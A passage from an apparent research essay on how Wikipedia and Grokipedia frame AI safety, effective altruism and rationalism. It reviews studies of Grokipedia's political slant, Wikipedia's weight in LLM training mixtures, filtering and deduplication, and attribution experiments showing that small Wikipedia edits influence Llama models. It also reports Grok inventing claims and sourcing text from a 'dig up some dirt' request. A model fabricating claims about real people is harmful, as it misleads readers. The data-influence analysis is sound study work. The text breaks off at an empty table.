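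The two studies seem to contradict each other on academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic websites among the 100 that Grokipedia cites most and only two among Wikipedia's top 100. The results probably differ mainly because they counted websites, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the work behind each link. A count of academic websites misses the scholarly books that Wikipedia's editors often cite through Google Books or the Internet Archive, or without a link. The figures from Mehdizadeh and colleagues are the better guide to how much scholarship each encyclopedia uses, at least for heavily revised subjects.

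Yasseri and Mohammadi found that, in the articles that diverge from Wikipedia, the news outlets Grokipedia often cites lean further to the right than Wikipedia's. The shift was concentrated in articles on history and religion, and on literature and art.

Wikipedia's account of the rationalists relies on journalism, so a change of sources could alter it a great deal. An encyclopedia that used less journalism and more user-generated content could give more space to the rationalists' own account, but it could also repeat whatever their opponents post. Grokipedia's article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt took a claim in its opening section from a conversation on X in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 1,050 citations to shared Grok conversations of this kind.

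A list of sources also doesn't show how an article uses them. An editor can cite a hostile New Yorker profile for its accusations or only for a date. Neither study checked whether the cited works support the sentences that cite them.

### Narrative structure and tone

Hadad and colleagues came closer to measuring framing by looking at who does what to whom in each article. They chose 395 widely read pages on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and used software to break sentences into an actor, an action and a target. Each sentence becomes a supportive, hostile or neutral link in a network. For example, "Kelly credited Trump for facilitating an Israel-Hamas deal" becomes a supportive link from Senator Mark Kelly to Donald Trump.

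The same people and organisations were central in both encyclopedias' networks, and more than three quarters of the actors showed little difference in how supportively or critically the text connected them with others. Association, one component of framing, thus seems to have survived much of Grok's rewriting. If the same held for articles about AI, a Grokipedia article that began as Wikipedia's would keep most of the links that Wikipedia's editors made between people and movements. But the method detects only relations between named actors, so it would miss a heading such as "Criticism" or the decision to put a scandal in the lead.

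To compare tone, Hadad and colleagues had a language model mark each sentence in the leads that praised the subject or dwelt on disputes. Pages with more praise in Wikipedia tended to have more in Grokipedia too, with correlations of 0.47 for American politics and 0.65 for geopolitics, where 1 would mean the same ranking in both. The results for disputes were similar. The exceptions were mainly in American politics, where the leads on Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Pete Hegseth and several others had more praise and less about disputes in Grokipedia.

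Hadad and colleagues write in their introduction that Grokipedia's wording is more "moralized" and more focused on conflict, but their results do not support so general a claim. They did not measure moral language separately, and conflict became less prominent for the political figures who stand out most.

Individual articles can differ more than these averages suggest. According to Observador, Wikipedia's article on gender opened by describing the social, psychological and cultural aspects of being a man, a woman or a third gender, while Grokipedia's opened by defining gender as a binary classification based on biological sex. Accepting either definition means taking a side in the dispute. Triedman and Mantzarlis compare articles on a criticised movement, masculism, which advocates for men's rights. Wikipedia's article cites many scholars who consider the movement anti-feminist or misogynist,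 while Grokipedia's states that its core claims "draw on verifiable statistics rather than ideology alone". They warn that they examined too few such articles to draw a general conclusion.

### Biographies of politicians

Politicians are the best-studied test of Grokipedia's slant, because researchers can compare the text with an independent record of where each person stands.

Vlahos and colleagues collected both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 people who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. They gave each politician the scores that experts had assigned to their party on nine scales, including economic policy and the rights of gay and transgender people. Four language models, Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek, rated every article from "strongly biased against" its subject to "strongly biased in favor".

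The models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles. Most of the bias was favourable. Grokipedia's portraits of politicians were more favourable the more right-wing their party was on economics. Support for gay and transgender rights was associated with less favourable portraits in Grokipedia and slightly more favourable ones in Wikipedia. The nine scales together accounted for 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's, so ideology was considerably more closely related to how Grokipedia described politicians.

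The four judges had very different standards, with DeepSeek calling 87% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. Vlahos and colleagues have not yet checked any of the ratings against those of human readers. They defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's rules do, which could have favoured Wikipedia, but removing the definition left 86% of the ratings in a test sample unchanged. The models may still rate Wikipedia's style as neutral, regardless of their instructions, if they learned from Wikipedia what a neutral article sounds like.

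Koch and Posztos used a classifier, a small program trained on political text, instead of general-purpose judges. For each sentence, it estimates the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's "lean" is the average of the first minus the average of the second. They compared articles on 1,162 American politicians in February 2026 and 1,614 in November, after the midterm elections.

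In February, 89% of Republican biographies leaned further right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Among Democratic biographies, 53% leaned further right, and the average hardly changed. Results for the same people were nearly identical in November, so the March rewrite had not removed the pattern. Koch and Posztos matched 98,013 biographies in all, most of them about people outside American politics, and the average shift across the full set was close to zero.

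They then compared the lean of 1,022 articles with how the politicians had voted in Congress, on a scale from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive). As voting records became more conservative, the text's lean rose about twice as steeply in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. The difference between the encyclopedias fits a simple line:

> shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

By this formula, a strongly conservative politician with a score of 0.5 moves right by 0.18. A Democrat with a score of −0.3 keeps the same score as in Wikipedia, and one with a score of −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and does not favour a party. But the formula's first term moves even a politician exactly in the middle to the right, so Grokipedia's American biographies seem both to stretch the spectrum and to shift it to the right.

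Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that person's supporters. They found no sign that it gave extra help to Republicans whose races Musk's political action committee had spent money on, but the comparison included only 27 of them and could not rule out a small effect. They also acknowledge that their classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing that politician's positions, so a longer account of a conservative's views on abortion might raise the score without endorsing those views.

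Some Grokipedia articles emphasize criticism of their subjects. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that the introduction to its article on Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, mentioned a backlash to her calling Israel a "racist state". The article on Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, drew attention to criticism that Musk himself had voiced of Starmer's record as a prosecutor. Vlahos and colleagues' finding on socially liberal politicians also suggests that Grok does not side with everyone it writes about.

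### Grok and Grokipedia

Grokipedia may not be a reliable guide to Grok's own views. In ratings that Vlahos and colleagues collected, Grok rated 65.6% of the Grokipedia articles as neutral, compared with 70.0% of the Wikipedia articles. The other three judges also rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, by wider margins.

Vlahos and colleagues take this as evidence that the slant comes from the text, not the judges. That inference is weaker than they suggest, because four models with a shared preference for Wikipedia's style could produce the same result. The ratings do show that a model can write an article under one set of instructions and mark it down for bias under another. xAI's instructions, the web pages Grok retrieved and the version of Grok in use all shaped the encyclopedia, and any of them may differ when a user asks the chatbot a question. Grok could therefore give even-handed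 answers about effective altruism even if Grokipedia's article on it were hostile.

### The dispute over the project

Musk justifies Grokipedia by arguing that Wikipedia has a left-wing slant and that its rules protect it. If editors accept "legacy media" as reliable and reject most alternatives, he argues, Wikipedia becomes an extension of those media. He promised that Grokipedia would tell "the whole truth". *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that he also promised it would exceed Wikipedia by orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy.

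His premise about sources is somewhat persuasive for the rationalist community, but it doesn't show that a model with looser rules will be fairer. As for the promises, Grokipedia had fewer articles than Wikipedia in early 2026, though its articles are usually longer, which gives them a kind of depth. None of the text comparisons measured accuracy.

Tuquero's review for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact found much copied text and less careful sourcing. Franziska Heine, who runs Wikimedia Germany, told Espinosa Wang that Grokipedia was full of prejudice and pointed to its coverage of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Others object that it has no named authors or open review process. The researcher Nina Jankowicz fears that such a system could introduce bias without the public noticing. At launch, the copied articles, which carried the Wikipedia notice, had a public log of Grok's changes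 that readers could check. The rewritten articles had no such log, although checking Grok's work mattered more there.

Two people who reviewed Grokipedia's entries about themselves had mixed opinions. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and later became one of its best-known critics, found correct information in his entry that Wikipedia's lacked, along with claims that Grok had made up. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found two entries about himself, one of which credited him with the career of a baseball coach of the same name. Yet he thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grok's ability to find details on obscure websites. That ability could matter more for small communities that have written a great deal about themselves online, such as the rationalists, than for a governor or a senator.

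### AI safety, effective altruism and rationalism in Grokipedia

None of these studies reports separately on Grokipedia's articles about AI safety, effective altruism, LessWrong or effective accelerationism, a rival movement that wants faster AI development. They do not show whether Grokipedia's articles share the framing markers in Wikipedia's, such as the mention of FTX in the lead on effective altruism or of neoreaction in the lead on LessWrong.

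The general findings allow only guesses about individual articles. At launch, Grok mostly copied Wikipedia's articles on computing and internet culture and mostly rewrote those on philosophy, society and individual people. By subject alone, the articles on AI safety and LessWrong were more likely to stay close to Wikipedia than the one on effective altruism or the biographies of the movement's leaders. But Grok was also more likely to rewrite articles with many references and frequent disputes among editors, which could easily include the one on LessWrong.

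The direction of any change is harder to predict. If Grok writes as a subject's supporters would, effective altruism and effective accelerationism would both get sympathetic articles, and a model trained on them would learn two flattering accounts that contradict each other. If Grok instead follows its owner's politics, one movement might get a much more favourable article than the other. The left-right measurements don't help much in deciding which is more likely, because effective altruism has no fixed place on that scale. A right-leaning author could praise it for preferring private charity to government programmes or attack it for its concern with distant strangers.

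A reader could check the markers in an afternoon, and the AI safety article would be the most informative place to start. Wikipedia's version leaves effective altruism and LessWrong out of the lead and the history, and a close copy would do the same. If Grok rewrote the article to include these movements, the two encyclopedias would give a model different accounts of what AI safety is.

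## How much of the training data is Wikipedia

The English Wikipedia contains a few billion tokens, and large models now train on trillions. Its influence therefore depends on how heavily developers weight it, and published records show very different choices. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia more than three times over. The Allen Institute for AI trained one of the best-documented recent models just once on about two thirds of Wikipedia, and later used Wikipedia passages to make practice questions.

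### Mixture weights and epochs

A developer assembles a corpus from several sources and decides what share of the training tokens each will supply. That share is the source's mixture weight. An epoch is one full pass over a source. Simple arithmetic connects them:

> epochs = mixture weight × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

Upsampling means giving a source a larger share of training than its size alone would give it.

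OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), is the usual historical example. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, with 60% drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 3% from Wikipedia. The filtered crawl contained 410 billion tokens, so training covered 0.44 of it (0.6 × 300 ÷ 410). Wikipedia contained 3 billion tokens, so these rounded figures imply that training went through it 3.0 times, though the paper reports 3.4. Using the paper's figure, a sentence from Wikipedia came up in training nearly eight times as often as a sentence from the filtered crawl (3.4 ÷ 0.44 = 7.7).

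Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the available text but 3% of training, because OpenAI's researchers sampled the datasets they considered better more often. They accepted a little overfitting as a result, where a model learns the exact wording of its training text at the expense of patterns that apply elsewhere. Wikipedia benefited less than a collection of web pages that OpenAI had gathered by following links, which made up 22% of training, about seven times Wikipedia's share.

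### Records from 2020 to 2026

Two other early corpora also gave Wikipedia extra weight. *The Pile* (2021), a public collection of 825 GiB of text, includes three copies of the English Wikipedia for every copy of its web pages. Meta trained *LLaMA* (2023) on Wikipedia in 20 languages about two and a half times, and on most of the other data once.

Recent records vary more. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues built a corpus entirely from public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two models on it, both called Comma. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the Allen Institute's model family and its training data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses a small data mixture made for research. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model whose training run outsiders can audit.

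| Record | Size of the Wikipedia source | Share of training | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | 3 billion tokens | 3% | 3.4 |
| *The Pile* | 6.38 GiB | 1.5% | 3.0 |
| *LLaMA* | 83 GB, 20 languages | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| Kandpal and colleagues | 57.4 GB, eight wikis | 8.6% | 6 or 12 |
| *Olmo 3* | 3.7 billion tokens, with Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.7 |
| *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* | 3.6 billion tokens | 6.0% | 0.2 to 0.8 |
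| *Manacá-1B* | 0.6 billion tokens, Portuguese | 3.1% | about 2 |
| *OPEN-1B* | No separate source | None listed | None listed |

The epochs for Olmo 3, Manacá-1B and the research mixture are calculated from the published token counts. The Common Pile's figure covers Wikipedia and seven sister projects, including a dictionary and a library of historical texts, so Wikipedia's own share is below 8.6%. The larger Comma model was trained on the whole mixture twice, so its epochs double.

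### Why the share has fallen

Wikipedia's share of pretraining fell about seventyfold between GPT-3 and Olmo 3. Much of the fall was unavoidable, because Olmo 3's pretraining mixture has 5.9 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as GPT-3 trained on, and Wikipedia has grown far more slowly. To keep Wikipedia's share at 3%, the Allen Institute would have had to train on it 48 times. Its researchers try not to repeat any source more than about four to seven times, and seven passes would have brought Wikipedia's share to only 0.4%.

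They didn't use that allowance. Only 4.24 million of the 6.67 million documents in the Wikipedia and Wikibooks source contributed any text to the mixture. An article such as the one on LessWrong therefore had more than a one-in-three chance of being left out of pretraining, unless a copy came in with the web pages.

According to *Olmo 3*, the researchers chose the weights by training many tiny models on different mixtures, measuring how well each one predicted the answers to test questions, and looking for the mixture with the best expected average. They did not aim to reward authoritative sources. The final mixture repeats code about three times and mathematical web pages about four and a half times, while Wikipedia's share hardly changed, from 0.040% of the available text to 0.042% of the mixture.

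Wikipedia's share remains high in corpora that leave out most of the web. It makes up 6% of the research mixture because that mixture includes only 24 billion tokens of general web text. Portuguese Wikipedia reaches 3.1% because the whole corpus has only 20 billion tokens. The Common Pile excludes ordinary copyrighted pages. Openly licensed news makes up 0.04% of Comma's training data, and the outlets do not include The New Yorker, Time or The New York Times. A Comma model would therefore have to learn about press coverage of the rationalist community largely from Wikipedia's summaries of it. These models are good candidates for separating Wikipedia's influence from that of the newspapers its editors cite.

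Some known mixtures upweight Wikipedia, but not all do, contrary to a common claim. The GPT-3, Pile and LLaMA mixtures upweight it. So does the Common Pile, where the wikis account for 3.1% of the filtered text and 8.6% of training, although Kandpal and colleagues gave the same six passes to research papers, Stack Exchange and openly licensed web pages. In Olmo 3, Wikipedia got almost exactly its natural share of pretraining. *OPEN-1B* doesn't upweight Wikipedia either. It combines two web corpora with code and mathematics, has no separate Wikipedia source, and makes 0.89 of a pass over all the data.

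A model with a missing entry may still have trained on Wikipedia, because web crawls also collect Wikipedia's pages. *Top scoring URLs using MEDU by MMLU Subset*, a working note from Marin, an open project to build language models, found Wikipedia repeatedly among the top sites in its scored web data. The shares in the table are therefore best read as minimums.

### Wikipedia in late training stages

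Pretraining often ends with a shorter stage called midtraining or annealing. Developers switch to their best data and gradually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model's weights. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that a model retains the most valuable data best if it sees that data during this stage. The stage also uses far fewer tokens than the rest of pretraining, so a few billion tokens make up a much larger share of it.

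Wikipedia often appears again in midtraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that guess whether a text was in a model's training data, reproduces the source lists for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The same 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks appear in both pretraining and midtraining. One pass over them would be a tiny part of pretraining but about 7% of the shortest midtraining run, which used roughly 50 billion tokens.

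*Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss multilingual model, lists 33 billion tokens of cleaned Wikipedia text in the last of five training stages. One pass through this text would make up about 2% of that stage and 0.2% of the 15 trillion tokens used across all five. The developers then reused the last stage's data mixture for about 70% of the training that taught the model to handle long documents.

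Olmo 3's midtraining has no plain Wikipedia articles, but it includes reading-comprehension questions and answers that another model, Qwen2.5, wrote from Wikipedia passages. This material makes up 3 billion of the stage's 100 billion tokens, slightly more than Wikipedia itself supplied in all of pretraining. In a trial run, it raised scores on one group of question-answering tests by nearly two points, with most of the gain on tests that ask about a given passage. Questions written from an article could keep its selection of facts but lose its order and adjectives. A model might learn that Sam Bankman-Fried funded effective altruism without learning how early the article mentioned it.

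Some developers expand encyclopedia text much further. Droste and colleagues trained their model, Soofi S, on a synthetic collection that includes rewrites in the style of Wikipedia, and repeated the collection five times in the main phase. They also used the German part of SYNTH, a dataset of over 41 billion words generated from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, or about 700,000 words per article. Most English Wikipedia articles are not among those expanded. For a movement with only a handful of articles, whether they are selected could matter more than any mixture weight.

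The categories in Soofi S's records also obscure Wikipedia's share. "Academic & Wiki" text makes up 8.0% of the main phase and 6.4% of the annealing phase, but these percentages include academic documents as well as encyclopedia articles.

### Quality filters

Wikipedia can also influence a corpus when developers use it as a standard for selecting other pages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* says that OpenAI's researchers selected Common Crawl pages for their "similarity to a range of high-quality reference corpora". The paper uses nearly the same phrase for the collections the researchers added to the training mixture, which included Wikipedia, so Wikipedia was probably part of the standard.

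In *LLaMA*, Meta's researchers report that they trained a classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia cites from random web pages, and discarded pages it did not classify as references. They also filtered pages with an n-gram model, a simple program that predicts each word from the few before it. An n-gram model trained on Wikipedia gives a low perplexity to pages written like an encyclopedia and a high one to slang, fragments and unusual jargon.

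These two standards would select different writing by and about the rationalists. A filter for encyclopedic style would favour a sober explanation of probability on LessWrong over a chatty magazine profile, while a filter for likely references would favour the profile, because Wikipedia's editors are more likely to cite it.

Developers can also include the pages that Wikipedia cites. The mixture in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* is 6.0% Wikipedia and 7.4% "Wikiref", a source whose name suggests text from Wikipedia's references. If so, Wikipedia's editors influenced more of the corpus by choosing sources than by writing articles. For effective altruism, those sources would include critical magazine pieces, the movement's forum and 80,000 Hours.

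More recent filters often use other standards. *Olmo 3* adapts one introduced with DCLM, an open web corpus. The Allen Institute's researchers trained a small classifier to recognise text like that in OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and model-written answers, and ELI5, in which Reddit users explain things in simple terms. They added conversations between people and chatbots to these good examples and used ordinary web text as the bad ones. This standard favours direct answers to questions, which might help a clear forum post as much as an encyclopedia article.

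The researchers sorted web pages into 24 topics and used the classifier to rank each page against others on its topic. In their illustration of the method, they discard the lowest 40% and repeat the top 5% seven times. A highly rated LessWrong post could thus appear seven times in the training data, while Wikipedia's article on LessWrong appeared once or not at all. The mixture also favours science and software over most other subjects, which would probably benefit a technical post on AI alignment but not a magazine article about rationalists' social lives.

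Educational value is another popular standard for selecting pages. *OPEN-1B* takes pages from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web text, and drops those that score below 3 for educational value, about three quarters of the total.

A filter that doesn't use Wikipedia as its standard of quality can still favor Wikipedia and the press. When Marin's researchers scored pages by their value for the subjects in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange came up repeatedly. Their highlights include The Guardian, The New York Times and Slate for the humanities and social sciences. For science and engineering, they include the discussion site Physics Forums, so a forum can do well under such a filter, at least in science. *Top scoring URLs using MEDU by MMLU Subset* counts pages per site, though, which gives large sites an advantage over small ones of equal quality.

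### Copies of Wikipedia and their removal

Many other sites republish Wikipedia's articles. If developers kept every copy, an article with 20 mirrors would have far more weight in the training data than Wikipedia's entry in a source list suggests. The Allen Institute's researchers point out that frequent copying weakly suggests quality, but they removed duplicates so that they could choose which pages to repeat.

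*Olmo 3* describes three steps for web pages. Exact matching removed 67% of the documents. The researchers then looked for near-copies, such as pages on different sites that differ only in their headers. They compared pages by Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of features two pages share by the number that appear in either:

> similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

This removed another 23%. In the last step, they deleted repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly a short paragraph, and left at least one copy of each. That cut 14% of the remaining text.

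Comparing whole pages can miss a rewritten article. Suppose the features are short runs of words, and an old and a new version of an article have 1,000 each and share 800. Their similarity is 800 ÷ 1,200, or 0.67, so both versions would be kept at the 75% threshold the researchers used for academic PDFs. The last step would then remove many of the paragraphs they share and leave the ones that differ. Deduplication can therefore reduce an article's total weight while preserving wording that Wikipedia's editors have since replaced.

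Deduplication can also favour an older copy. From each group of near-copies, the researchers kept the page with the latest crawl date, which records when the crawler visited, not when someone wrote the text. A mirror that the crawler visited last could therefore replace a newer page from Wikipedia itself.

Web copies of Wikipedia articles may also remain alongside the separate Wikipedia source. OpenAI removed near-duplicates within and across its datasets. But *Olmo 3* describes its web deduplication as applying to web pages, and its Wikipedia text comes from an existing collection, so the same article could appear in the web data and in that collection.

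The date of the Wikipedia text matters too. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, but its Wikipedia text dates from March 2023, before the Zizians became widely known. Its web pages run to the end of 2024 and could include later versions of Wikipedia articles. LLaMA's copy dates from June to August 2022, a few months before FTX collapsed, so its article on effective altruism could not have mentioned the bankruptcy that now appears in the lead.

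### What repetition adds

*Manacá-1B* cites earlier research that found repeated text to be nearly as useful as new text for up to about four epochs. *Olmo 3* cites research that found rapidly diminishing returns after a few repetitions. On this evidence, GPT-3's second and third passes over Wikipedia were almost as useful as the first, but the larger Comma model's twelfth pass was probably much less useful.

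This research mainly concerns how well models predict text in general, rather than the effect of repeating one article. A fourth pass over Wikipedia's article on effective altruism adds no new facts, while four different newspaper articles would add facts and probably other framings. But every pass gives the model another chance to learn the article's exact associations and phrases. Repetition could therefore strengthen one account of the movement even if it does little for the model's general ability.

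*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) tracks prediction error as small models train repeatedly on a limited source, which in some experiments is Wikipedia. The researchers kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up because points within a run are hard to compare when the rate is falling. Developers usually lower the rate in midtraining, so these curves can't show whether a late pass over Wikipedia helps more than an early one.

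A small share of the training data may also have a disproportionately small effect. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) studied small, fact-dense datasets mixed with web text, in models of up to 1 billion parameters. How much a model learned from the dataset could change abruptly at a certain share of the mixture, below which it learned almost none of the facts, even after long training. If the same applies to large models, halving an article's exposure could reduce its effect by much more than half. But facts about these movements appear in many places, so the threshold may matter less for them than for facts found in only one dataset.

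### The movements' own writing

None of the corpora in the table lists LessWrong or the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, as a separate source. Their posts are mixed in with the rest of the web pages. For C4, an older filtered version of Common Crawl, the Washington Post built a tool that reports how many tokens come from any website. In *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart*, Willison used it to look up his own long-running blog and found 189,767 tokens, about 0.0001% of the corpus. This suggests that a crawl may hold much less of a site than its author has written.

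Suppose that Wikipedia's five main articles on these subjects and its article on TESCREAL have 10,000 tokens each, or 60,000 in total. At GPT-3's rate of 3.4 epochs for Wikipedia, a model would process 204,000 tokens from them. It would process as many tokens from forum posts, at the filtered crawl's rate of 0.44 epochs, if the crawl contained about 230 posts of 2,000 tokens each, or about 464,000 tokens. At Olmo 3's average rates, about 37 posts would be enough.

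The forums have published many thousands of posts, so they very likely supply far more text than the Wikipedia articles. The table illustrates a crawl with 20 million tokens from LessWrong and 10 million from the EA Forum. Both numbers are assumptions, not measurements.

| Source | Assumed size in tokens | Tokens processed at GPT-3's rates | Tokens processed at Olmo 3's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Wikipedia articles | 60,000 | 204,000 | 41,000 |
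| LessWrong | 20 million | 8.8 million | 11 million |
| EA Forum | 10 million | 4.4 million | 5.5 million |

On these assumptions, a model trained with GPT-3's data weights would process about 65 times as much text from the two forums as from the articles, and one trained with Olmo 3's would process about 400 times as much. Even if the assumed forum sizes were ten times too large, the model would still process much more text from the forums. The Olmo 3 column uses the average for all web pages, so strict filtering could lower the forums' figures, while heavy repetition of well-rated posts could raise them.

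Copies of Wikipedia articles would narrow the gap a little, as would related articles such as the biographies of MacAskill and Yudkowsky, but neither is likely to close it.

### Volume and authority

Most writing on LessWrong is not about LessWrong itself. A post on decision theory adds thousands of tokens to the volume of rationalist writing without describing the rationalist community. Newspapers may well supply more of the passages that do describe the movements than either Wikipedia or the forums. In the research mixture, news articles make up 8.8%, Reddit posts 11.9% and Wikipedia 6.0%.

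The volume of text should matter most for how a model learns the ideas of AI safety. The forums contain long arguments about alignment and possible catastrophes, with objections and replies, and a few encyclopedia articles can cover only a fraction of them. A model is therefore more likely to learn a particular argument from forum posts and research papers than from Wikipedia.

When a user asks for an introduction to a subject, Wikipedia could influence the first paragraph of the answer much more than its token count suggests. If the user asks what effective altruism is, the closest match in a corpus may be a text that begins by answering that question. *Manacá-1B*'s developers even put each Wikipedia article's title before its text, so the model repeatedly trains on a subject's name followed by a definition. Forum members seldom define their own movement for one another, and when they do,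 they may assume knowledge that an encyclopedia's readers lack.

That advantage comes from the form of the text and doesn't require a model to recognise Wikipedia as an authority. The training penalty does not depend on a source's reputation. Developers can, however, weight a source in the training mixture according to their judgement of it, and a model may learn to associate certain styles or source labels with reliable facts, which training experiments can test. Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate small model on each source in the Common Pile and found that the amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its quality. They measured quality by performance on general tests, so the result does not show whose description of a movement a model will adopt.

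### What developers of closed models disclose

Nobody outside the companies can calculate Wikipedia's share of the training data for the chatbots most people use. OpenAI published GPT-3's data sources in 2020, with the sampling weight and number of epochs for each, but its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company built the dataset. Developers of closed models now generally describe their data in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and synthetic text. Those categories do not show how much of the text is Wikipedia, which copy a company used, or whether it also used Wikipedia as a standard for filtering other text.

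Models with downloadable weights are often not much better documented. Droste and colleagues observe that most such releases disclose little about their training data beyond a total token count. They document every source in their own data but cannot release the text of one, a licensed archive of 916 German newspapers and trade publications. A closed model could draw on similar archives, and even a complete search of the public web would then miss some of what it learned about these movements.

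## Experiments that change the training text and measure the model

Records of training data show how much of an encyclopedia a developer used, but only experiments that change the text can measure its effect on the model. The closest test for Wikipedia used volunteers' edits about animal welfare, with small models and very little text. Larger experiments on Chinese state news and on text about AI systems more closely resemble how developers build chatbots, but don't involve an encyclopedia.

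### The animal-welfare edits

Pro-Animal Wikipedians is a loose group of volunteers who add sourced passages about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. One passage describes a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from caged hens and an animal-welfare organisation's complaint that progress was slow. The edits follow Wikipedia's rules, but they change which facts an article includes and what it associates with a company. This makes them a reasonable stand-in for the kind of framing in question in articles about effective altruism or the rationalists.

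In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) examined 125 of these edits across 115 articles. Gnauck belongs to the group, and the researchers disclose their ties to animal-welfare organisations. They used two open models from Meta's Llama family, one with 8 billion parameters (weights) and one with 1 billion.

### Comparing gradients

Their first method relies on gradients. For any piece of text, the gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the model's loss would rise fastest. (Loss is the usual name for the training penalty.) Training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Write *g*(*d*) for the gradient on a training document and *g*(*q*) for the gradient on a question. If the training program takes a step of size *η* on the document, the loss on the question changes by about

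> change in loss on *q* ≈ −*η* × (*g*(*d*) · *g*(*q*))

When the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the document also makes the question's text easier to predict. The alignment of two gradients is their cosine similarity, the measure that Triedman and Mantzarlis applied to passages of text. It compares only the gradients' directions, which helps because long or unusual documents can have very large gradients. In a toy model with two weights, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have an alignment of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have an alignment of zero. TrackStar, the method that Brazilek and colleagues used, builds on this idea and works on models with billions of parameters.

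The researchers took 36 animal-welfare sections from 31 articles and paired each with another section of the same article, such as a company's history or store locations. They then wrote 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 about other topics involving the same companies and people. For each question, they used TrackStar to rank all 72 sections by how closely they aligned with the question in Llama 3.1 8B.

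Half the sections were about animal welfare, so by chance they would make up 50% of the top five. On the animal-welfare questions, they made up 68% of the top five and 63.7% of the top fifteen. On the other questions, they made up 51.7% of the top five, which is no better than chance. Both sections in each pair came from the same article, so the article's popularity or general quality is unlikely to explain the result.

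However, the high ranking could simply reflect shared topic and wording. A question about a supermarket's animal-welfare policy uses many of the same words as a section on that policy, so an ordinary keyword search would probably rank the section highly too. TrackStar also ranked only the 72 sections the researchers supplied, using weights that Meta had already trained. The ranking doesn't show that the edits were in Meta's training data, or that Llama would have answered differently without them.

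### Removing a document

The second method addresses the counterfactual more directly. It asks how much worse the model would do on a question if one document had been missing from training:

> influence of *d* on *q* = loss on *q* without *d* − loss on *q* with *d*

The researchers used a method called MAGIC, which records each step of one training run and works backwards through the steps to estimate what each document contributed. This avoids the obvious approach of retraining the model once for every document.

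For this test, the researchers gathered 118 animal-welfare sections and 118 random passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the 236 documents for one epoch using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They repeated the run with five random seeds, each of which put the documents in a different order.

In all five runs, the ten documents with the most influence on the animal-welfare questions were animal-welfare edits. On unrelated questions, four to six of the top ten were edits, about as many as expected by chance. The average edit lowered the loss on animal-welfare questions by 0.0028 to 0.0039 more than the average control passage did. On unrelated questions the difference was 0.0001 to 0.0006, and it was statistically significant in four of the five runs. These figures suggest that the edits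 had a very small effect on unrelated questions, although Brazilek and colleagues write that they had none.

The researchers also checked MAGIC's estimates by leaving out groups of documents. In each of ten runs, the rank correlation across five groups was a perfect 1.00. They report a probability of less than 10⁻²³ for each result, which is too low because five groups can be ranked in only 120 ways. Ten perfect results are still good evidence that the method worked on this dataset.

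Specific, dated facts had the most consistent influence. The section on the restaurant group's egg promise reached the top ten in four of five runs, and a supermarket's commitment for 2027 did so in at least three. Scorecard ratings and short statements of a politician's position seldom ranked near the top. If the same held for effective altruism, a dated account of FTX's bankruptcy would have more influence than a sentence about some critics' dislike of the movement.

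The weakness of this test is its control text. The random Wikipedia passages differ from the edits in topic, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the volunteers' framing from the effect of the topic, animal welfare. A press release on animal welfare from an egg producer might also have reached the top ten. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the edits with animal-welfare text by other writers.

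### Fine-tuning and perplexity

The third method is the easiest to interpret. The researchers trained one copy of the 1-billion-parameter model on the 118 edited sections and another on the 118 control passages, then measured how well each predicted both sets. Their measure was perplexity, which is calculated from the average loss per token:

> perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts the text as well, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

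| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on control text |
|---|---|---|
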